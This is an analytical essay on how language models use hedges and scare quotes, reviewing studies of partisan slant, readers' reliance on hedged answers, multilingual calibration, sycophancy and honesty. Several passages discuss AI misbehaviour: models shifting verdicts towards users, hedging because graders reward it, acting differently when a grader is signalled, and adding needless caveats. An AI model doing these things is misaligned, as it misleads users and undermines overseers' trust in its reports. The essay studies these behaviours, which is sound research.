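Readers' judgements are another possible standard. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a study by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw more of it.

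When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more. These answers more often contained words like "balance", "complex" and "sides", so cautious wording can make an answer seem fairer. But Phan and colleagues' 38 techniques include calling an issue complex and sensitive, because a model can do this to protect one side from criticism.

Both could be right, because the raters judged individual answers. An answer that calls abortion complex sounds fair on its own. It may not be fair if the model also calls gun ownership simple, but someone who reads only one of the answers can't notice the difference. Similarly, whether scare quotes are fair depends partly on how the model treats the other side's terms in other conversations. Hall also warns that a factually correct answer may seem slanted and an incorrect one neutral.

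Models can also give different users slightly different political answers. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an experiment just before the November 2026 midterm elections in which 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant shift. Model judges found outright voting advice in only two of 576 answers to questions that asked for it.

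The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone. Putting the other party's vocabulary in scare quotes would probably have changed the tone, so these preliminary analyses are indirect evidence that ChatGPT wasn't doing so on a large scale for partisan users.

### A test with mirrored terms

A direct test would use pairs of terms that opposing sides choose for themselves, such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life". Researchers would ask a model many times, in separate conversations, to explain the American abortion debate, using one term or the other without quotation marks. They would then count the answers that put the term in quotation marks, ignoring exact quotations and sentences about the word itself.

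In other conversations, they would ask the model directly whether, for example, "pro-life" is a misleading name for people who want to restrict abortion. The counts in this table are invented, and each is out of 100 answers.

| Model | Puts "pro-choice" in scare quotes | Puts "pro-life" in scare quotes | Calls "pro-choice" misleading | Calls "pro-life" misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
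| B | 10 | 46 | 12 | 49 |
| C | 45 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 48 | 50 |

Models A and B use the marks identically, but only B's marks agree with its verdicts. The difference between the two gaps makes this precise:

unexplained gap = (marks on "pro-life" − marks on "pro-choice") − (verdicts against "pro-life" − verdicts against "pro-choice").

For A this is (46 − 10) − (50 − 48) = 34. Its marks suggest a low opinion of one side's name that doesn't appear in its answers when it is asked. For B it is (46 − 10) − (49 − 12) = −1. B's marks convey a stance that its answers also contain, and the better place to look for political bias is in its verdicts, which can at least include reasons.

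Model C puts both names in scare quotes, which is even-handed but may irritate readers on both sides. Model D calls both names misleading about half the time but almost never puts them in scare quotes, perhaps because they are the established names of two movements. So the absence of scare quotes doesn't show that a model endorses a term.

One pair of terms would prove little, since one term could really be more misleading than the other. With dozens of pairs, such differences should partly cancel out, especially if people from both parties helped choose them. The terms in each pair should also be about equally common and equally old. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models use terms typical of Democrats in Congress more than those typical of Republicans, but notes that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "balanced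 budget". GPT-2 tends to put new words in quotation marks, which suggests that models may do the same with unfamiliar terms for reasons unrelated to politics.

The people who sort the quotation marks by purpose might also be biased. Replacing each quoted term with a blank before they read the sentence would hide which side the term belongs to. Some cases would become impossible to classify, but probably not most, given that Shmidman and colleagues' classifier detected much of the irony in Hebrew columns with the quoted word hidden.

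Varying who introduces the term would also be useful. The user could introduce it in one version, a politician in an article the user pastes in could do so in another, and in a third nobody would. A model that marks a term only when the user has used it is dismissing its users' vocabulary, whatever their politics. If it marks only the terms of the user's opponents, it is flattering its users, but a count averaged over all users could still look balanced.

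### "Feelings" and "beliefs"

Quotation marks around words for a model's own mental states raise the same problem, but without involving party politics. If a chatbot writes that it has "feelings" about a poem, the marks might mean that it has no feelings, that nobody knows whether it does, or that it has something English has no word for.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues for caution with words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks". A language model on its own predicts which words are likely to come next. Like an encyclopedia, it can contain the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but in his view it can't literally have beliefs because it has no means of checking its words against the world. He accepts such words as shorthand as long as everyone understands them that way, and he leaves open whether some system built on a language model could deserve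 them. His main example is a simple question-answering program, and his point about checking applies less clearly to the many current systems that can search the web and test their own code.

Shanahan himself uses scare quotes when he allows that a model perhaps "knows" which words usually follow others, and when he writes that a simple chatbot doesn't "really" know where Burundi is. He explains the marks around "really" in a footnote. He is asking whether people would still use the word "know" once they understood how the system works, and isn't assuming a hidden fact about what knowledge is. Few readers could have inferred this from the marks alone, and chatbots' answers don't usually include footnotes to explain them.

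Readers can also mistake what a model's scare quotes cast doubt on. In 'I "believe" the reform passed in 1998', the quotes express doubt about whether "believe" is the right word for what a model does, but a reader could easily take them as doubt about the year.

Here too, researchers could ask the model in separate conversations whether it has beliefs or feelings, and compare its answers with its use of scare quotes. If it put "feelings" in quotation marks in one conversation and described its feelings without them in the next, the marks would probably reflect the style of the conversation. Consistent answers would be harder to interpret, because developers train models in how to describe themselves, and that training could produce both the marks and the answers.

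## How do readers act on a model's hedges?

People rely less on a model's answer when it contains a hedge. This best protects them from errors when the model hedges mainly on its wrong answers. If it hedges on right and wrong answers alike, readers give up some good answers along with the bad ones. A hedge can also make criticism easier to accept, even if the model would give the same verdict every time.

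The evidence in this section covers hedges and, in one case, numerical scores. Experiments on scare quotes have measured how people respond to human speakers and writers, but nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot's scare quotes change what its readers do.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no help from AI. The other three groups saw the same eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. The answers came from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, but this early experiment is still a useful starting point.

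In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
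| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges changed all four measures by a statistically significant amount, and impersonal hedges changed none of them. All three groups rated the system about equally trustworthy.

Accuracy rose by nine points even though the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. One reason is that the AI was right only half of the time, while people without it got 74.2% of the questions right, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help.

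The first-person hedges also seem to have made people more careful with every answer. People who saw these hedges were right on 73.6% of questions when the AI's answer was unhedged and 75.7% when it was hedged. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges, though they come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable. Readers may have taken "I'm not sure" as information about the whole system. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the group that saw impersonal hedges.

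Impersonal hedges produced a larger gap in agreement between hedged and unhedged answers. Agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. With first-person hedges, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. First-person wording had the stronger effect overall, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but a developer who wants users to notice which answers to check could reasonably prefer impersonal wording.

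Neither kind of hedge came close to removing the harm from wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and hedged, people's final answers were right 52.0% of the time with first-person hedges and 48.0% with impersonal ones. People without AI got 64.7% of those questions right.

### The same hedges in different places

Which answers a model hedges can make a large difference to the reader. In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The reader relies on 90% of the unhedged answers and 40% of the hedged ones, and looks up the rest.

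Suppose first that the hedges track error. The model hedges 300 answers, of which 240 are wrong and 60 are right. That leaves 640 right answers and 60 wrong ones without a hedge. The reader relies on

640 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.4 = 600 right answers, and

60 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.4 = 150 wrong answers.

Now suppose that the model hedges 300 answers at random. About 210 of them are right and 90 are wrong, the same proportions as among all its answers. The reader relies on

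490 × 0.9 + 210 × 0.4 = 525 right answers, and

210 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.4 = 225 wrong answers.

The reader relies on 750 answers in both cases, but 75 more of them are wrong when the model hedges at random. The table also includes a model that hedges every answer and one that never hedges. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 questions the reader ends up getting right, depending on how often looking up an answer succeeds.

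| Hedging | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Share of relied-on answers that are right | Final score if looking up works 80% of the time | Final score if it works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks error | 600 | 150 | 80% | 800 | 750 |
| Random | 525 | 225 | 70% | 725 | 675 |
| On every answer | 280 | 120 | 70% | 760 | 640 |
| None | 630 | 270 | 70% | 710 | 690 |

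With the last three patterns, 70% of the answers the reader relies on are right, which is simply the model's overall accuracy. If the model hedges the same share *h* of its right and wrong answers, then

P(right | hedged) = 0.7*h* / (0.7*h* + 0.3*h*) = 0.7.

The *h* cancels out, so the result is the same whether the model hedges a tenth of its answers or all of them. Uniform hedging gives the reader no information about which answers to check. It can still change how many answers she relies on, which helps if her other sources are better than the model and hurts if they are worse. In the experiment with medical questions, people's other sources were better, which is why even random hedges could help.

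Uniform hedging may also soon lose its effect. A new user may learn from it that the system makes mistakes, which is useful the first time. After a few weeks of seeing "probably" in every answer, she may well stop noticing the word, go back to relying on 90% of the answers, and miss a "probably" that she needed.

### Hedges on actual errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed and badly placed hedges using real mistakes. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece to an AI, which picks a piece and places it. The AI can see pieces that the person can't. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people in Britain, who judged from the describer's position whether the AI had chosen the right piece.

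With GPT-4.1's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not distinguish them from the right ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message. They also added a hedge to the messages for about half of the wrong placements, but to none for the right ones. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

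The descriptions account for some of that improvement, because a reader who asked for a pink spiral can object when the message describes a blue one. People rated how likely the placements were to be correct on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 77.6 to the original placements, 67.3 to those with descriptions, and 56.1 to those with descriptions and hedges.

The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, which no deployed system could do. So they also tested hedges based on the model's own estimates, asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one and adding a hedge when the estimates were widely spread. Readers rated these messages about as confident as those with well-placed hedges (56.6 against 58.5), but their decisions did not improve because the hedges, though interpreted correctly, were on the wrong messages.

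These hedges followed a measure of the model's uncertainty, much as faithful calibration requires, but that did not make them useful. The test was harsh, however, because on the placements that people judged, the model's estimates separated right from wrong no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). On the full set of placements, the AUROC was 0.65. A better measure of uncertainty might have produced useful hedges.

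### What models know and what readers think they know

When models answer factual questions, their confidence has been a better signal than that. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old, from the probabilities each model gave to possible answers. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 75% and 78% of the time.

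Readers did much worse. Across all the experiments, 301 people estimated how likely the models' answers were to be right, knowing only the question and the model's explanation. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers rated a right answer higher than a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' measured confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent explanation may therefore offset some of the effect of a hedge at its start.

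The researchers then kept only the ratings where the opening happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matched hedges would help, but it comes from filtering existing data, and no participant used a system that hedged this way.

Judging an answer better doesn't always lead to a better decision. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, using only the model's response and their own knowledge. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Like the reader in the example whose searches work only 60% of the time, they would have done slightly better on those questions by relying on the model.

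More detailed signals can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

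Villavicencio and colleagues used numbers and colours, so their results may not apply to verbal hedges. One possible explanation for the results is that marking a few doubtful words makes the rest look verified. A model that hedges two sentences in a long answer could likewise make all the others look verified.

### Hedges in other languages

Languages differ in how much their speakers hedge, so a hedge that works as a warning in one language may seem like ordinary politeness in another. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines the models' wording and readers' responses to it.

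The researchers first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included ten sample answers, half confident and half hesitant, so that the models would express some degree of certainty each time. GPT-4o followed the habits of each language's speakers fairly well. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak ones such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong, such as "I am 100% sure".

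When GPT-4o used a strong marker, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model was wrong in 39% of such answers and the smaller one in 49%. In Japanese, the smaller Llama model was wrong in 70% of its confident answers, compared with its normal error rate of 69% on those questions, so its confident wording was as uninformative to readers as uniform hedging would be.

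To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak markers. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they read only the opening of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They never saw the answer itself, so only the wording could influence their choice.

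The researchers calculate overreliance risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often confidently worded answers were wrong. In English, for example, the risk is 0.663 × 0.113 = 0.075.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
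| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese figure is about 1.6 times the English one, but it applies only to confident answers. At most 41% of GPT-4o's Japanese markers were strong, so a Japanese user would see such answers less often than a German user would. A measure of total risk would also need to include how often each kind of marker appears.

However, the same people relied on answers that expressed low confidence more often in Japanese than in English, while French and German showed no clear difference. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese readers discount hedges because they are so common. This is plausible, but people also relied more on answers that expressed moderate or high confidence in Japanese, which discounting hedges wouldn't explain. They may have been more willing to trust any answer with a confidence marker in Japanese.

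### Where the message gets lost

A hedge helps a reader only if the model has a signal of its own reliability, its wording follows that signal, the reader interprets the wording correctly, and she acts on it sensibly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* examines the first three conditions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi.

The largest measured loss in calibration occurs when a model is asked to hedge, before anyone reads its answer. Researchers tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a model only had to choose an option, the probability it gave its choice had an average calibration error of 0.11, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 11 percentage points. When it had to phrase its answer with a hedge, the error rose to 0.28, although the researchers still measured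 only the probability, not the wording. Asking for a hedge seems to have distorted the confidence that the hedge was meant to express.

Stating confidence as a percentage was the least accurate method, and hedges did somewhat better. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference wasn't significant. The order of the methods may not hold outside multiple-choice questions. In a smaller test with free-form answers, hedges (error 0.49) and word probabilities (0.54) both did poorly.

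More is lost when people interpret the words. Seven to ten native speakers of each language read 80 answers and gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than most others to the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most certain ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from its choice of words.

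Readers of the same language disagreed too. For 11% of the answers, their ranges fell into groups that didn't overlap, and in Japanese the share was 25%. One Japanese answer meant roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be *a*". Some readers took the double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others took it as moderate doubt. The real disagreement may be larger, because the researchers had excluded anyone who gave a very low number to a confident answer or a high number to a doubtful one. That rule removes careful participants who interpret hedges unusually as well as careless ones.

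In one study, confident answers sounded less sure to Japanese speakers than to speakers of other languages, yet in the other, bilinguals relied on confident wording more in Japanese than in English. Both results can be true because how sure an answer sounds and whether to rely on it are separate judgements. A reader used to modest wording may take it as a sign of a sensible adviser. Developers therefore can't predict reliance just by asking people what probability a phrase expresses.

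### Hedging to soften a disagreement

Suppose a user asks whether she was wrong to read her flatmate's diary, and the model would answer yes every time. It could reply, "You were wrong to read it," or "I can see that you were worried about her, but I think reading it was probably a mistake." Both replies give the same verdict, but "I think" presents it as a judgement she is free to question, so she can consider it without first admitting fault. "Probably" leaves room for circumstances she hasn't mentioned. Neither hedge has to reflect doubt about what the model would conclude from her account.

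Psychologists call this style conversational receptiveness, which means using language that signals a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Besides hedging, it includes acknowledging the other person's perspective, pointing out areas of agreement and phrasing things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from sycophancy, in which the model's verdict shifts towards the user's. If a user loves a poem that a model would otherwise judge bad, a receptive model can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still describe its flaws, whereas a sycophantic model calls it good, though its tone can be curt.

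Some existing tests of sycophancy confuse it with receptiveness, partly because they count indirect wording as a warning sign. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum that told people they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the tests scored them as much more sycophantic.

They then showed pairs of such comments to 200 people. Receptive versions of comments by humans scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. When asked which version the person would be more likely to listen to, participants gave an average of 1.00 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the receptive version. For comments by models, the two figures were only 0.13 and 0.24, probably because those comments were already fairly receptive. Participants who agreed that the person had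 behaved badly also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy for that person doesn't explain the result.

The experiment doesn't isolate hedging, since the rewrites could also add acknowledgements and remove harsh words. The participants were also predicting someone else's reaction. It is still unclear whether "I think" alone makes people more willing to accept criticism of their own behaviour.

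Asking a model for a gentler tone can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues compared models' verdicts on conflicts that the user described in the first person with their verdicts on neutral third-person accounts. A score of 0.5 means the first-person account made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote a reply and then revised only its style, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies were still much more receptive than before.

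Polite hedges can mislead a reader who needs a fact. Suppose a user believes a contract expires on 30 July, but the model has the signed contract, which gives 30 June. If the model replies, "I think it may be 30 June", the user could mistake politeness for doubt and keep the wrong date. The reply "I can see why you expected July, because the first draft had that date, but the signed contract gives 30 June" is just as considerate, since it acknowledges the user's reasoning, and it states the date without a hedge.

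## When does a misleading marker make a model dishonest?

A needless hedge, or a scare quote that isn't meant, can mislead a reader without being a lie. Whether it is also dishonest depends on what dishonesty requires, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. The answer rests mostly on argument, because the closest experiment tested plain statements without hedges or scare quotes.

Suppose a reform passed in 1998, and a model would give that year in each of 20 separate conversations. It tells one user, "The reform probably passed in 1998." It tells another, "The 'reform' passed in 1998," although it calls "reform" a fair name for the bill whenever anyone asks. The word "probably" expresses a doubt and the quotation marks around "reform" express an objection, but neither appears in the model's other answers.

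### Lying, misleading and not caring

On the traditional definition, a liar says something she believes to be false and wants her listener to believe it. Suppose a model knows that a bill passed, but answers that it "probably" passed, or uses scare quotes when reporting the vote. Neither answer fits the definition. The first is still true if "probably" only means that the chance is above one half, and the quotation marks in the second don't change the claim about the vote.

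A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. In an old story, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when his pursuers, who didn't recognise him, asked where Athanasius was. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. A writer who is sure of a claim can mislead in the same way by adding "probably". Readers assume that a writer who was sure would have left the word out, so they conclude that the writer is unsure.

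Some philosophers think misleading is less bad than lying because the listener draws the false conclusion herself, but that excuse is weak for distancing markers, which do little except express a reservation. A reader who takes "probably" as a sign of doubt is reading the word normally. The students in Härtl and Seeliger's experiment found it fairly incoherent for a speaker to deny what an ironic "so-called" conveys, which suggests that people hold speakers responsible for it.

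For scare quotes, the answer depends partly on how they convey a reservation, which is disputed. If they do so by convention, as Wislicki argues, then using them without having a reservation is close to making an insincere statement. If readers infer the reservation from context, using them this way is more like Athanasius's reply, which was true but misleading.

Athanasius also meant to mislead, and it is hard to say whether a model means anything by a hedge. A faulty fuel gauge misleads drivers, but nobody calls it dishonest. Athanasius, unlike the gauge, chose his words for their effect on his pursuers. Training could produce something similar in a model without any conscious plan. Graders in Liang and colleagues' experiment gave higher scores to image descriptions with added hedges and stock openings. If a model learns to hedge because hedges make graders overlook its errors, its hedges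 exist because of their effect on a reader, and "dishonest" starts to seem like the right word.

Researchers could test whether a model's hedges depend on who is reading by asking it the same questions with and without a sign that a grader will check the answers. The hedges depend on the reader if the model hedges more when the sign is present but its measured confidence stays the same.

A model may also hedge out of habit, writing "probably" in every answer whether or not it is sure. This is similar to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech whose author doesn't care whether it is true. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic hedge this way. He gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5 calling a claim literally wrong but a weaker version of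 it plausible, and writes that such language seems to have little to do with whether the claim is true. This is one user's impression, and some of the claims may have been too strong. One could test his complaint by giving a model claims that are correct exactly as stated and counting how many it weakens.

The broadest standard counts any mismatch between a model's wording and its internal state as insincere, regardless of intention. It is the easiest to measure, but it would also count a mathematician as insincere for politely writing "I think there may be a problem on page 3" when she is sure there is one.

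| What dishonesty might require | "The reform probably passed in 1998" | 'The "reform" passed in 1998' |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | No | No |
| A false impression | Yes, if the reader takes "probably" as doubt | Yes, if the reader takes the marks as an objection |
| An intention to mislead | Unclear, but training that rewards hedges could produce something like it | Unclear, and nobody seems to have tested whether training rewards scare quotes |
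| A mismatch with the model's other answers | Yes | Yes |

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Plain statements also convey something about the speaker. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation of this puzzle, known as Moore's paradox, is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with asserting the first. If so, "The reform passed in 1998" conveys belief without any marker, and adding "probably" conveys less confidence.

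Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise the paradox. They selected 200 everyday claims generated by a language model, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three versions of each by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Twelve models judged whether the sentences made sense when an imaginary speaker, Robin, said them sincerely. Eleven were open models from the Qwen, Gemma and K2 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning.

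All the models except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning ranked the sentences as people do. They accepted "but that's okay" most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't make any family of models accept it more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. This version raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for the sentence that ends "but that's okay". The models' judgements reflected the fact that somebody reading aloud doesn't vouch for the words, much as a writer doesn't vouch for a word they quote.

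To find out how the models reached these judgements, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. It starts with a literal listener, who considers every situation in which a sentence is true. The speaker prefers sentences that help this listener work out her situation. A more sophisticated listener then infers which situations would have led such a speaker to say what she said.

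If all situations are equally likely, the probability that the speaker says sentence *u* in situation *s* is proportional to

A(*s*, *u*) / (number of situations in which *u* is true),

where A is 1 if the speaker may say *u* in that situation and 0 if she may not. In the worked example, "The gate is closed" is true in three of four situations and Moore's sentence is true in two. When Robin is reading aloud, she may say either, so the probability that she says Moore's sentence is

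(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.6.

The value of A depends on what entitles someone to assert a claim. One proposal is that people should assert only what they believe, and another is that they should assert only what their evidence justifies. The proposals give different answers for a visitor to a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but can't bring herself to believe that it is safe. She may say, "It's safe, but I don't believe it is" under the second proposal but not under the first, which would let her say that the skywalk isn't safe.

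The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. The Qwen and Gemma models and Claude Haiku 5.5 fitted the belief rule best, and nearly all the models predicted that the visitor would say the skywalk wasn't safe. So most of them treat assertion as expressing belief, at least when they predict what someone else will say.

The models' ratings as listeners often didn't match their ratings as speakers. Several models that had ruled out Moore's sentence for the visitor on the skywalk still considered her likely to have said it. Depending on the model family, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers when they used reasoning, and 2% to 34% when they didn't. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the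 paradox as a fact about certain sentences and apply it as a rule, without working out what an assertion requires of the speaker.

Some of the mismatch may come from turning graded ratings into yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model gives Moore's sentence a probability of 0.04 on the skywalk, 0.36 in the classroom and 0 everywhere else. A consistent listener who hears the sentence should give the skywalk a probability of 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1. A cut-off between 0.04 and 0.1 would wrongly count this model as inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues calibrated the ratings for each model, which may reduce the problem.

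A bigger limitation for questions of honesty is that the models judged Robin's sentences, not their own. A model could correctly judge that assertions express belief and still write assertions that conflict with its other answers, as people do when they lie.

The same method could test distancing markers. "It probably passed, and I'm certain that it did" sounds odd, and so does 'The "reform" passed, and "reform" is exactly the right word for it'. If models also judged these sentences odd, that would show they associate each marker with a reservation. Researchers could then check whether the same models use the markers when they have no reservation.

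### Does a model hold a stance to misreport?

One objection is that a model has no stance, so its markers can't misreport one. A model can write as a minister who praises a reform or as an opponent who mocks it, and it isn't obvious that either voice, or the default chatbot voice, is the model's own. Agreement between repeated answers may show only that the output is predictable. Shanahan's doubts about whether a language model can literally have beliefs also support this objection. Zheng and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether models can assert anything. If models can't, they also can't make insincere assertions.

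The argument that a model has no settled opinion to misrepresent is stronger for words than for facts. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, all ten models shifted towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. If a model's opinion of "reform" depends on who is asking, its scare quotes around the word may not misrepresent any settled opinion.

A marker can mislead readers even if no belief lies behind it. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but it misleads passengers if it lists a train that never runs. If a model gives the year 1998 in 20 conversations out of 20, adding "probably" leads the reader to expect that it sometimes gives other years. She may spend ten minutes checking the date because of a doubt that doesn't show up in the model's behaviour.

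This answer works well for hedges, because researchers can measure a model's confidence, though imperfectly. It is less certain to work for scare quotes, because nobody seems to have measured whether models judge words consistently. But inconsistent judgement wouldn't excuse using scare quotes. Suppose a model calls "reform" a fair name in 11 conversations and a misleading one in nine. Scare quotes would then convey a settled objection that the model doesn't have. The model would do better to write "the bill", or to say that people disagree about the name.

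Stable behaviour is enough to make a marker misleading, but not dishonest. "Dishonest" fits best when a model uses the marker because it creates a false impression, for instance because training rewarded that effect. Without evidence of this, "misleading" is the more accurate criticism, and developers have good reason to fix the problem either way.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) tells Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, and never to try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication.

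The needless "probably" in one answer about the reform breaks the rule on confidence whatever the reason for it, because it conveys less confidence than the model has. The unmeant scare quotes in the other answer clearly break the rule on false impressions only if Claude is trying to create one, so quotes it adds out of habit might not break that rule.

Anthropic also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a failure of honesty. A hedge added to avoid an argument would count, even if it led nobody to a false belief.

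The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's reason for this strictness: people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about the world and about themselves. A model does both when it hedges, since "probably" in an answer about 1998 gives the reader information about the reform and about the model.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That would count against both hedging needlessly and leaving out a hedge that is needed.

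The new Spec also keeps objectivity as a default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. This would rule out putting scare quotes around a term to please a user who seems to dislike it.

OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to people's preferences instead, so it matters whether a model treats hedges as style. If a user likes confident prose, the model should use shorter sentences and fewer polite phrases, but it should still hedge when it is unsure of the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

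In one example from the October 2025 version of the Spec, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI (2025) marks a reply as a violation if it gives the distance in kilometres without mentioning the conflict, because this misleads the user. The distance is correct, so OpenAI was already prohibiting more than false statements.

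That version also required a concise disclaimer in sensitive medical, legal and financial advice. When a user reports getting dizzy when they stand up too fast, the flat reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. The approved reply says that this condition is typically the cause, explains what can bring it on and says when to see a doctor. Its hedges are reasonable because dizziness has many possible causes and the model hasn't examined the user.

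A standard disclaimer that the model isn't a professional can be true and useful, but it doesn't indicate doubt about a particular answer, because it appears however sure the model is. OpenAI also rejects a reply that answers a question about buying shares with little more than such a disclaimer and generalities about goals and risk.

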